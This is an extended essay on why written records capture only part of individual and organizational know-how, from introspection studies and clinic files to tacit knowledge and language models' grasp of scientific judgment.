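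Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some weaknesses in their own case. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would have an effect were no better than their subjects' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A hint that doubles how often people give an answer is not the answer's only cause, so a student who said she named Tide because her mother used it may have been partly right. Each correlation in the table also compares only five details. Critics soon added that the study of the job application used unsuitable statistics, and that a reanalysis showed the readers had some real insight into what had influenced them.

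Philosophers have also disputed what the stocking study tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Introspection might reveal the process without revealing the causes. This may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it doesn't help someone reading a committee's minutes to find out why one student got money and another didn't, because that reader wants to know the causes.

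The most serious challenge comes from a 2025 paper by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights had average correlations of .80 and .86 with the weights fitted to their choices in two studies of homes, and .57 in a study of films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices. Morris and colleagues argue that studies in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone used a full weighted sum of the attributes, when only 40% of participants in the 2025 paper did. Many of the others took shortcuts, such as going by one attribute.

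The two sets of results can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues gave people a labelled list of attributes to choose by and then asked about the items on it. The position of the stockings was not on any such list. People may know fairly well how they weigh the things they think of as reasons, but be almost unaware of other influences. If so, members of a hardship committee could report accurately how much rent and dependants count, but not notice how much a round number puts them off.

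Experts' accounts of how they decide partly match their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson cite a review of studies that asked clinicians and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each cue, then compared their answers with weights fitted to their decisions. Researchers later made the same comparison with judges in court. The review found serious discrepancies between the stated and fitted weights, but most of the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were simply reciting what they had learned in training. If so, experts' stated reasons would be more useful as a record in professions that explicitly teach their members how to decide, whether or not the experts are introspecting.

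### Interviewing specialists to build programs

Programmers met the same difficulty when they tried to turn specialists' answers into software. An *expert system* is a program that applies if-then rules, which its builders usually got by interviewing a specialist. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built one called MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections. They worked out several hundred rules with doctors, largely by discussing cases. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu and colleagues, 1979), outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing where they came from. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, and none of the Stanford doctors in the comparison scored higher.

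Asking experts could work, but it was slow. A doctor might notice a missing rule only when the program got a case wrong. Randall Davis, a member of the group, wrote a second program, TEIRESIAS, to show the doctor which rules had led to the mistake so that he could correct them. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence, and builders of expert systems soon spoke of the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

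Even a rule that worked could leave out what the doctor knew. William Clancey found this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule treated alcoholism as evidence about which bacteria were causing a patient's meningitis, but only if the patient was over 17. The age limit was there just to keep MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The doctors and programmers found this too obvious to state, so a student who had only the rule could easily have thought the limit had a medical meaning.

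In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. One came from interviews with plant pathologists, and a program derived the other from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new plants, the rules from cases ranked the correct disease first about 98% of the time, against about 72% for the rules from interviews. This supports the preference for cases over stated rules that Polanyi found in the common law. But the program worked only from 35 descriptors that people had judged worth recording, such as the condition of the leaves and the time of year.

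### When nobody can check the outcome

Decisions can therefore reveal a policy that the person making them can't state, provided somebody has recorded the cues. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, limits his claims to cues and outcomes that are "codable". An equation can't give a weight to the hardship panel's calls to tutors, because nobody recorded them.

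These studies also had something to check the experts' judgments against, such as a later diagnosis or a student's record. A psychologist could fit an equation to the hardship panel's awards without any such check, and it might predict the next award quite well. But Goldberg needed the true diagnoses to work out how much accuracy the clinicians lost, and how much they gained, by departing from their own weighted sums. There is no comparable record of which awards were fair, so when the panel departs from its usual pattern, the equation can't show whether the panel was careless or saw something in the case that deserved an exception.

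Dawes admits that nobody could measure what a graduate school really wants, which he calls "professional self-actualization", but he thinks a weighted sum of a few relevant scores is still better than intuition. He considers it a weak objection that long-range outcomes might give different results, because nobody had produced a case where they did. His argument is reasonable for outcomes that are merely distant, but less convincing for fairness, where people disagree about what the outcome would be.

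His best example of a disputed aim is the choice of a bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered and got three answers: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal, and the city council accepted the bullet with the highest score. Deciding which three things to score had taken harder judgment than setting the weights, which had limited effect because all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet whatever weights one chose.

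In 1970 Dawes proposed that his university's fellowship committee use a points system to share out cuts between departments, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted a points system because it had realised that it couldn't defend cuts made by intuition.

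## Why organizations' documents show a surface, 1967 to 1997

Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained themselves because a researcher asked them to, while people in organizations routinely explain themselves to a boss, a court, a funder or an inspector. Between 1967 and 1997, several sociologists and management scholars asked how such readers affect what people write. They concluded that much of the writing is an *articulated surface*, the part of a practice that people put into words, often to justify it or present it to others. They gave different reasons for this, and the reason affects where a franker account might be found.

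### A clinic's thin files

Garfinkel (2000), *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* ("Good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records), is the German translation of a chapter published in 1967. In it, the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes a study he did with Egon Bittner at the psychiatric outpatient clinic of the University of California, Los Angeles. They wanted to know what criteria the clinic used to select applicants for treatment, so they planned to follow a group of applicants through intake, evaluation and treatment. They expected to find the information they needed in the clinic's folders. After a first attempt, they had to hire sociology graduates to read the folders and let them infer answers that the folders didn't give directly.

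The table gives some of the results for 661 cases, in percentages.

| What the researchers looked for | In the file | Inferred | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Name of the first therapist | 96.2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Why the clinic turned an applicant down | 71.4 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Applicant's occupation | 39.0 | 5.4 | 55.6 |
| Applicant's motivation for therapy | 28.4 | 39.6 | 32.0 |
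| Whether the intake conference was planned or improvised | 9.6 | 45.8 | 44.6 |

The files were good on who had seen the patient but much poorer on things a clinician might have weighed, such as motivation. The researchers had to drop some questions, including why treatment ended.

Part of the reason was the time it takes to collect information. A clinician learns a patient's sex at a glance, but a work history takes longer. Garfinkel thought that having many more record keepers would not have solved the problem, though. Candid reports carry risks for a clinician's career, and even a conscientious clinician may distort a case. For example, a form may require a yes or no when he knows that either answer would mislead. He could add a note in the margin, but he knows of so many such cases that he would end up annotating the whole form, so he ticks a box instead.

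Garfinkel's main explanation depends on two ways of reading a file. Anyone who knows the conventions can read a record of instalment payments and work out what has happened so far. The clinic's folders were useless when read that way. They made more sense as material for showing that the clinic had kept its side of what Garfinkel calls a contract, the general understanding that patients put themselves in the clinic's hands and that the clinic owes them proper care. Staff kept what they would need if someone later asked whether a patient had received that care. The mechanism is *liability*, in a broad sense that covers answering to superiors and the public as well as to a court. Garfinkel claims that the need to answer for the treatment comes first when staff decide what to keep, but he doesn't claim that the files describe only what should have happened.

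Haste alone would produce some of the same pattern, since a name takes a second to write. Garfinkel replies that the same gaps recur across clinics and persist despite attempts to close them. That counts against carelessness, but haste could still explain the gaps because all clinics are busy. He also didn't compare clinics that had more to fear from complaints with those that had less.

*The Settings and Procedure of the Study* (Bittner, 2013), a chapter reprinted from Bittner's 1961 dissertation, describes another gap, which arose before there was any folder. Bittner was trying to trace people who had applied to the same clinic, most of them by telephone. If the social worker on duty was busy, the switchboard operator asked for a name and number, and five to ten callers a day refused. Social workers also left out calls that they judged irrelevant to a psychiatric clinic, though they knew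 that many of these were veiled requests for help. Bittner estimated that about a fifth of the calls were lost for each of these reasons, so the records covered at most about 60% of the people he wanted to trace.

He asked the social workers to note down the calls they would normally leave out. They gave him about 50 notes, but only 14 identified the caller. Seven of those callers were already in the register, and the first three phone numbers he tried for the other seven were wrong.

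A social worker who decides that a caller's question about LSD is only a question has, in effect, turned someone away. Part of the selection Garfinkel wanted to understand took place on the telephone and went unrecorded, so even perfectly kept folders would not have included it.

### What people profess and what they do

Garfinkel's clinicians knew more than they wrote, but Chris Argyris and Donald Schön thought that people's accounts of how they act could mislead even themselves. *Chris Argyris*, an article on the education website infed, quotes the distinction they drew in their book *Theory in Practice* (1974). When people are asked how they would behave in a certain situation, they usually give their *espoused theory*, which they profess and believe they follow. Their *theory-in-use* governs what they actually do. *Resource papers in action research* explains that Argyris and Schön assume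 that people's actions follow a theory too, so the distinction is more than a gap between words and deeds. Few people realise that their theory-in-use differs from the theory they profess, and fewer still know what it is.

An interviewer therefore has to reconstruct the theory-in-use from behaviour, because asking for it won't reveal it. Argyris often had people write up a difficult conversation in two columns, one for what each person said and one for what the writer thought but didn't say. In a later exercise he gave executives sentences that a manager, Y, had used to tell an older colleague that his work had fallen below standard. The executives judged how well Y had done and what he should have done differently, then wrote out how they would tell him this. They typically found Y too blunt and judgmental, and then criticised him in the same way. The dialogue they wrote showed their theory-in-use,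 which differed from the theory they espoused in their advice.

Here people's *self-image* makes what they write differ from what they do, and it would do so even if nobody feared a complaint. Coastal Cluster's *Annotation for Theory in Practice* summarises the pattern that Argyris and Schön called Model 1, in which people pursue their own goals, try to win, hold back negative feelings and emphasise rationality. People who act this way have little reason to notice it, because part of their aim is to seem reasonable.

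A weakness of the method is that the researcher has to infer a person's theory-in-use. Argyris found Model 1 in nearly everyone he studied, so a critic could suspect that he found it because he was looking for it. The exercise with X and Y is harder to dismiss, because the executives supplied both the advice and the dialogue that contradicted it. It also gives some hope of learning from text, because a careful reader can see in the dialogue what the advice leaves out. But organizations publish very few such conversations, though they publish a great deal of advice about them.

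### Structure for show

The Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan looked for the cause outside the organization. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argue that many organizations adopt their formal structure (the chart of offices and programmes, and the goals and policies that link them) because the surrounding society considers it proper, whether or not it helps. Most theorists had assumed that organizations had such structures because they coordinated work well. Meyer and Rowan argue that having them gives an organization *legitimacy*, which brings money and protection from blame. A company might pay for an econometric analysis that nobody reads or believes, because investors have more faith in a plan that comes with one. If the plan fails, its managers can show that they decided prudently.

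General rules often don't suit particular cases, so an organization that enforced them strictly would hinder its own work. Meyer and Rowan think organizations deal with this by *decoupling*. The formal structure stays in place on paper, while staff work things out informally and managers avoid looking too closely. People assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith. Stated goals also become vaguer. For example, a hospital promises to treat patients but doesn't promise to cure them.

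Meyer and Rowan expect this gap between documents and practice mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated. If they are right, documents will be furthest from practice where the aim is hard to measure, which is where a reader most needs their help. Collecting documents from more organizations may not help much either, because Meyer and Rowan expect organizations in the same field to share a formal structure while differing in what they do. For example, a hundred universities could publish nearly the same hardship policy while their committees decide cases differently.

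The paper is theoretical. It offers six propositions and suggests studies that might test them, but it presents no data of its own and uses examples only as illustrations.

### Auditing the controls

Meyer and Rowan predicted that organizations of this kind would keep inspection to a minimum and make what remained ceremonial. Twenty years later, however, Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors can seldom judge the teaching or treatment themselves, so they check the organization's own controls, including whether it has a procedure and whether the paperwork shows that staff followed it. To be auditable, the organization has to produce records that an auditor can follow. Inspection of this kind produces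 a lot of text that may be quite accurate about the controls but contain little about the work they are supposed to control.

Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organization may keep the audit away from its real work, which is decoupling again. Or the audit may change the work, because people start doing what they can document. Power called this colonization. Someone who studies only the archive would then have more accurate documents, but only because the practice has changed to match them. Power's book interprets a trend without measuring it, so it doesn't show how common either outcome is.

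### A longer entry in the minutes

Suppose the university tells the hardship committee that "Approved, £400" is no longer an adequate record. The secretary now writes that the committee considered the application under its published policy, that no member declared a conflict of interest, and that the committee approved £400 in view of the student's exceptional circumstances. The entry is much longer, but it still leaves out the student's religious objection to the loan.

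The phrase "exceptional circumstances" is there to limit liability by bringing the award within the rules without setting a precedent. The reference to the published policy supports the panel's legitimacy by reassuring the university and its donors that it is a proper panel. The line about conflicts of interest is for the auditor, who can check that it appears in every set of minutes but can't check whether the grants were fair. The members' self-image affects what the secretary never thinks of writing. Because the members believe they take each case on its merits, nobody suggests minuting their doubts about broken laptops.

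If the university promised never to use the minutes in an appeal, the secretary could safely write about the loan. The minutes would still leave out the laptops, because the members wouldn't mention them even in their private diaries. If the auditors stopped coming, the line about conflicts of interest might disappear, but nothing would replace it.

### Display that binds people

Official documents still have some value as evidence. Meyer and Rowan deny that the confidence an organization displays is fraudulent. They argue that people who publicly commit themselves to its official front also commit themselves to making things work backstage. A rejected student can cite a published criterion in an appeal, and if such appeals succeed, panel members will start to avoid awards they can't explain. Dawes's fellowship committee had made a similar change when it adopted a points system.

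A document constrains people more when someone can catch them departing from it. A student can hold a panel to a fixed limit for food much more easily than to a promise of fairness, so this reply is weakest for aims that are hard to measure.

Staff also need some records for their own work. In *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (1997), Marc Berg and Geoffrey Bowker treat a patient's record as a place where several stories about patients and organizations are at stake. They noticed that when a record was temporarily missing, hospital staff were unwilling to do anything of consequence for the patient, which suggests that records don't exist only to satisfy lawyers. But a useful record doesn't necessarily show directly what happened. Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh (2015) spent 187 hours observing how staff in two British general practices put data onto patients' records, concentrating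 on the back-office work of summarising and coding. A researcher who later counts the codes may be counting someone's judgment of what a doctor's note meant.

### Reading an evasive document

The clinic's own staff had little trouble understanding the folders that Garfinkel's coders could not interpret. He compares the notes in them to remarks in a conversation, which can be brief because the listener already knows the subject. A clinician responsible for the case knew how such notes came to be written and could fill in what they left out. Similarly, someone who has sat through many committee meetings knows that "after discussion" often means somebody objected. An evasive document is therefore evidence for a reader who knows what people in the writer's position normally write.

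Anyone can learn what is normal by reading enough minutes. To learn what a departure from the norm means, a reader also needs some cases where she can find out what actually happened. Even then, the lesson may not apply in another office. Garfinkel points out that whenever the clinic changed a procedure, the terms on its forms could change meaning even if the wording stayed the same.

Public inquiries provide some of those cases, because they collect both official papers and testimony about the same events. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, for example, published both minutes of government meetings and WhatsApp messages between people who attended them. But governments hold inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so a reader who learned from them might come to see cover-ups even in routine minutes.

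### Writing with fewer readers in mind

Other candid writing escapes only some of the four mechanisms. Richard Crossman, a British cabinet minister in the 1960s, kept a diary to show how government worked behind its official record, and in 1975 the government failed in court to stop its publication. He wasn't writing for an auditor, but he meant to publish, so he still had a self-image to protect. On the website Academia Stack Exchange, people who have served on university admissions committees tell applicants how they read a personal statement. Those who post under a pseudonym have little to fear from their employers, but readers can't check that they ever sat on a committee. Private email between colleagues is often more useful than either, because much of it is the work itself.

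Even scholars who watch people at work may leave out the same things that organizations' files do. Crabtree, in *On the Practical Availability of Work-Practice*, quotes an unpublished manuscript in which Garfinkel takes up the sociologist Harvey Sacks's complaint about a "missing interactional what" in studies of organization. Sacks meant roughly that these studies leave out how people actually get the work done together.

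The developers of most leading language models don't publish their training data, so it is hard to know how much candid writing the models learn from. *The Pile*, an open collection that Leo Gao and colleagues assembled in 2020, gives some idea. A US regulator released about half a million emails from the energy company Enron during an investigation, and these make up roughly 0.1 percent of the collection. It also includes posts from Stack Exchange and chat logs in which volunteers help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Programmers do much of their shop talk in public, so a collection like this is likely to contain far more of it than of shop talk among people who hand out hardship grants.

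Files that organizations keep private, like the hardship committee's, may not survive. The University of Washington requires its clinics to keep each patient's treatment contract, along with related correspondence and notes, for six years after the contract ends and then shred them. People also write less freely when they expect others to read what they write. At hearings in Edinburgh in January 2024, the Covid inquiry examined a 2020 chat in which a senior Scottish official reminded colleagues that a freedom-of-information request could cover their messages and told them to clear the chat.

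## Know-how held by groups, from laser builders to gravitational-wave physicists, 1974 to 2026

People who work together can make up for sparse written records by talking to one another. Harry Collins, the sociologist who later studied the sapphire measurements, began in the early 1970s by asking how much of a skill people learn through conversation and how much from print. He chose to study laser building because a laser either works or it doesn't, so he could tell whether the builders had learned the skill.

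### Seven laboratories and one laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building one reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people there and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

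Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a transfer of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links, and in four of them someone had spent a period at the other laboratory. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

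Some of this was secrecy. The universities saw each other as competitors, and one scientist said he always told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

But the builders also left out details that they didn't know mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench because it was heavy. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so it had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current), and the laser failed. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and could do so without having heard of inductance.

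Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct, but they did not specify how much error the laser would tolerate.

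Collins admits that he picked a field that suited his thesis. It was so new that nobody had learned its techniques as a student, whereas in an older field a degree would have supplied more of the necessary knowledge. The literature was also improving. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. In his sapphire study, Collins suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could make results easier to reproduce.

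### Know-how that can die out

A skill that nobody writes down may disappear when the people who have it retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

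Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from history and from interviews with nuclear weapon designers. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, puts the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most, and shrinking. The designers insisted that their computer programs had not removed the need for human judgment. Countries that tried to copy an existing design also took longer than the inventors had. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a war and had to build an industry as well as learn a skill.

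Builders gradually learned why their lasers worked and published what they learned, so the written record caught up with their skill. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the record can fail to catch up when a practice stops, because each year fewer people remain who could write down what they know.

### Routines that firms remember by performing

In these two studies the skill belongs mainly to individuals, who pass it to one another. A group may also have *collective competence*, meaning that it can do things no single member could do or fully describe. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave an influential account of how this works in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They thought a firm kept most of its know-how in *routines*, its regular ways of getting things done. A routine works roughly like this:

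1. Each member can perform a number of tasks.
2. A message tells a member which of them to perform now. It may be an order, a form in a tray or just the date.
3. The member knows what such a message means in this firm, and acts on it.
4. The result serves as a message to somebody else, who does the same.

Nobody in a firm needs to know the whole sequence of its work. People forget what they don't practise, so the firm keeps its knowledge mainly by using it. AcaWiki's summary of *An evolutionary theory of economic change* quotes the book's phrase that firms "remember by doing". Nelson and Winter saw that this made imitation hard. A firm that opens a second factory can keep checking it against the first, while a rival that sees only the product has to work out the rest for itself.

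Suppose the adviser who presents cases to a hardship committee forwards a student's bank statements to the finance officer only when something looks odd. The finance officer has learned to check carefully anything the adviser sends, though they have never discussed it. Then a new adviser arrives and forwards every statement, as the manual requires. The finance officer no longer knows which statements looked odd to the adviser, so the committee has lost its best check on false claims.

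Routines can also outlast the reasons for them. Levitt and March (1988) point out that routines pass on the lessons of experience but not the history behind them. The committee may ask for three months of statements because of a fraud nine years ago that no current member has heard of. The members would have to guess why the rule exists, just as someone reading the archive would.

It is easy to overstate how much of this know-how lies outside people's heads. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005) call routines "repositories of organizational capabilities", but as AcaWiki notes, routines ultimately reside in what individuals know. The adviser and the finance officer each knew something, but neither could have described how their two habits combined to catch false claims.

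### A flight deck and a ship's bridge

A crew landing aircraft on a moving ship can't rely on today being like yesterday, as a routine needs it to be to work well. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, studied flight operations on an aircraft carrier. About 6,000 people worked on board, in jobs from handling munitions to baking bread, according to Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*, a podcast episode with the carrier's commanding officer.

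Weick and Roberts explain the carrier's reliability by what they call a collective mind, a pattern of actions that people relate to one another *heedfully*. They took the word from Ryle, for whom acting with heed meant more than acting from habit. In Weick and Roberts's account, a sailor who directs aircraft does her own job (*contribution*), understands how it connects with the work of the fuel crew and pilots (*representation* of the system), and fits her actions to what the joint operation needs at that moment (*subordination*).

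She can do each of these with more or less care. If everyone becomes a little less careful, accidents become more likely even though each sailor is as skilled as before. A crew could therefore lose much of its collective competence in a week without losing any members, and a list of the crew's qualifications would not show the change.

Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations* describes the flight deck as a way to "exemplify" these ideas, but an example doesn't test them. Part of the collective mind is also in individual minds. In his work on the Mann Gulch fire, which killed thirteen American firefighters in 1949, Weick writes that people can run the group in their heads and that each can take over a role someone else has vacated.

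The parts are easier to see in a case the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), where a US Navy team works out a ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone. A colleague logs the bearings, and another draws them on the chart as lines, which cross at the ship's position. They repeat this every few minutes. The team also relies on surveyors they never met, whose measurements are recorded in the chart.

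On one voyage the gyrocompass failed as the ship was coming into harbour, and the team had to correct each bearing by adding several numbers by hand. They worked haphazardly at first, but after a few dozen bearings they had settled into an efficient way of dividing the sums. Hutchins argues that nobody designed this arrangement, and that the team was using it before any member could have described it.

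The ship's log would show the bearings but not who had added which numbers. Hutchins could reconstruct the arrangement because he had recordings, and because the sailors had to say the numbers aloud to each other. Groups are easier to study in this respect than a pianist with a private feel for the keys, because people who depend on one another usually have to say, write or show what the others need, and an observer can record that. Some coordination is still not recorded, as when a sailor notices that a colleague is overloaded and waits a moment before reading out the next bearing, without saying why.

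### What a steward will not trade away

Unlike navigators, who soon find out if they were wrong, people who look after an institution may never know. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the American sociologist Philip Selznick described what good stewardship requires. He saw an organization as a tool that its owners could replace with a better one. In his view, it becomes an institution when people come to value it for more than the job it does, and its leaders then have to protect those values as well as run it efficiently.

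A leader therefore has to know which commitments define the institution. Suppose a donor offers to double the hardship fund if the grants go only to students with good marks. Accepting that condition would turn the fund into an academic prize, whereas the committee can raise or scrap its ceiling for food without much thought. The published criteria may include both the ceiling and the principle of need without showing that only the ceiling is negotiable.

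Selznick also thought leaders had to judge whom to trust. He recommended close central control while an institution was forming and more delegation once its staff shared an outlook, because they would then make sound decisions without detailed orders. This judgment is partly about timing, because if an institution grows before enough of its people understand its purpose, newcomers may change that purpose without anyone deciding to.

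Written records capture such judgments poorly. An archive records the gifts a university accepted more reliably than those its head discouraged in conversation, and it rarely shows that somebody waited a year before promoting a colleague. If the wait was wise, usually nothing happened as a result. A patient reader could still learn something from thirty years of budgets, which would show what the university cut first in hard times and what it kept until the end, even where this differed from its mission statement.

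Selznick's book offers interpretation and examples but no way to check who has understood an institution correctly. A leader who refuses the donor may be defending the fund's purpose, or just its old habits.

### Could a group write it all down?

In the 1990s management scholars and economists asked how much of such know-how a firm could put into writing. The Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka was optimistic. In a 1994 paper he described four stages in which people turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back again. An apprentice picks up a skill by working alongside someone. She finds words, metaphors or models for it. Colleagues combine these with other explicit knowledge, such as a design. Then people practise the result until it becomes second nature.

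His best-known example is a bread-making machine. The prototypes made bad bread, so a developer at Matsushita trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed how he stretched the dough. She called the movement a "twisting stretch", and the engineers put ribs inside the machine to imitate it.

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray (2000) thought people called knowledge tacit too readily. A group of experts may seem to work without written guidance because its members learned the guidance years ago and no longer look at it. In other cases nobody has written the guidance, because too few people would use it, or for too short a time, to justify the work of inventing terms, testing descriptions and keeping them up to date. On this view, the laser builders' know-how was unwritten because they were few, they were competing and their machine was still changing, not because language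 couldn't capture it.

Haridimos Tsoukas (2003) replied that Nonaka had misread Polanyi. For Polanyi, people rely on tacit knowledge while they attend to something else, so it isn't a body of content ready to be put into words. Tsoukas thought the developer had produced a useful instruction about dough but had not turned the baker's skill into words. The baker still knew what to do when flour behaved oddly. Tsoukas allowed that people can talk about their skills and point out things others have overlooked, but the talk doesn't replace the skill.

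Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, answer such critics by treating tacit and explicit knowledge as the ends of a continuum. Tsoukas seems to be right about the baker, but the machine still made good bread. For anyone who wants a machine to do a job, that matters more than whether the baker's knowledge was "converted". The economists are right that knowledge often goes unwritten because writing it down is expensive, but publishing it can also do harm, as it would if a hardship committee published its doubts about broken laptops.

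### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. People could state *relational* tacit knowledge, such as the length of the laser's wire, if they made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, depends on the body and brain, though an engineer could use physics to build a machine that balances.

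*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because a rider has to know what a driver's glance means in that city. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) reports Collins's view that individuals are like parasites feeding on their society's knowledge. Collins thought collective knowledge was the hardest kind for machines, because nobody knew how to build a machine that could take part in a society.

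He explains the difficulty by contrasting a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute the same way every time. Someone who greets everybody the same way will eventually seem rude, foreign or mad, because the right greeting depends on who is there and what has just happened.

The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are blurred in practice. Taber presents craft knowledge that fails to transfer between laboratories as collective, while Collins now uses his laser to illustrate the relational kind. A hardship committee has both kinds. Its discount for broken laptops is relational, because a member could explain it in a minute, but its sense of what a student needs is collective. In 1995 a mobile phone was a luxury, and now a student can hardly enrol without one. Committee members changed their minds about this along with everyone else, without any committee deciding it.

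### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne have since applied this scheme to language models. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in April 2026, they ask how scientists decide what not to read. They start from a 2014 study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that rejected the standard way of detecting the waves. A university physics professor had written it, and one recipient praised its clear text and figures, but none of the recipients chose to pursue it.

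Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. He added that training had directed their attention elsewhere. The physicists mentioned the paper's style. They had never heard of the journal, the paper's author or any similar article by that author, who had little record of achievement. The author list and citations looked incestuous. The paper also seemed to be a typical attack on relativity, long after physicists had lost interest in such attacks.

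Collins and Thorne argue that nearly all of these judgments are tacit, and that physicists acquire them mostly by talking in small groups whose members trust one another. Language models have no access to that talk. They learn from what physicists write, and the most important writing comes after the experts have argued about an idea and largely settled it.

Several items on the list look easier to get from text than this suggests. A program can count how often physicists cite a journal and detect that an author cites mainly his friends. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria, but they argue that physicists wouldn't accept a statistical measure of what is worth reading, because it would rule out everything new. Physicists sometimes consider a wild idea if they respect the person who proposes it, as they did when Joseph Weber claimed that his detectors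 were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. A fixed limit on self-citation wouldn't work either, since Collins and Thorne's own paper might exceed it.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), a related study, tested how models handle settled physics. It compared ChatGPT 5.1 with a model that drew on ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts many papers by scientists outside the mainstream. Experts marked both models' answers to six questions about gravitational waves. On whether the waves exist, ChatGPT scored 7 and 9 out of ten, and the model using viXra papers scored 1 and 0. So a standard model can reproduce the physicists' consensus without having joined their conversations, but a model given the wrong papers will explain fringe physics just as fluently. The study doesn't test questions that experts still dispute, which is where Collins and Thorne expect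 the trouble.

### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Their own experiment uses the Monty Hall puzzle. A game show has a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should accept, because door A still has its original 1/3 chance of hiding the car, which leaves door B with a 2/3 chance.

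In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the prize was. About a year later ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think that either the model had learned from online discussion of the puzzle or its developers had corrected it by hand, and that its reasoning had not improved.

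To test this, the researchers needed a puzzle nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they told 20 models that the few survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 recommended switching. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but only in passing or to say that it made no difference. The researchers also asked people, and discarded four of the 14 replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original puzzle. The remaining ten all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to the car, since a goat gives milk and needs no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay with door A, which has a 2/3 chance of hiding one.

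The difference is striking, but the two groups did not take quite the same test. The researchers explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, but gave the models only the question. A person who has just heard the answer will wonder why the puzzle now includes an apocalypse. The people also weren't better at everything, since two of them thought the remaining doors had equal chances.

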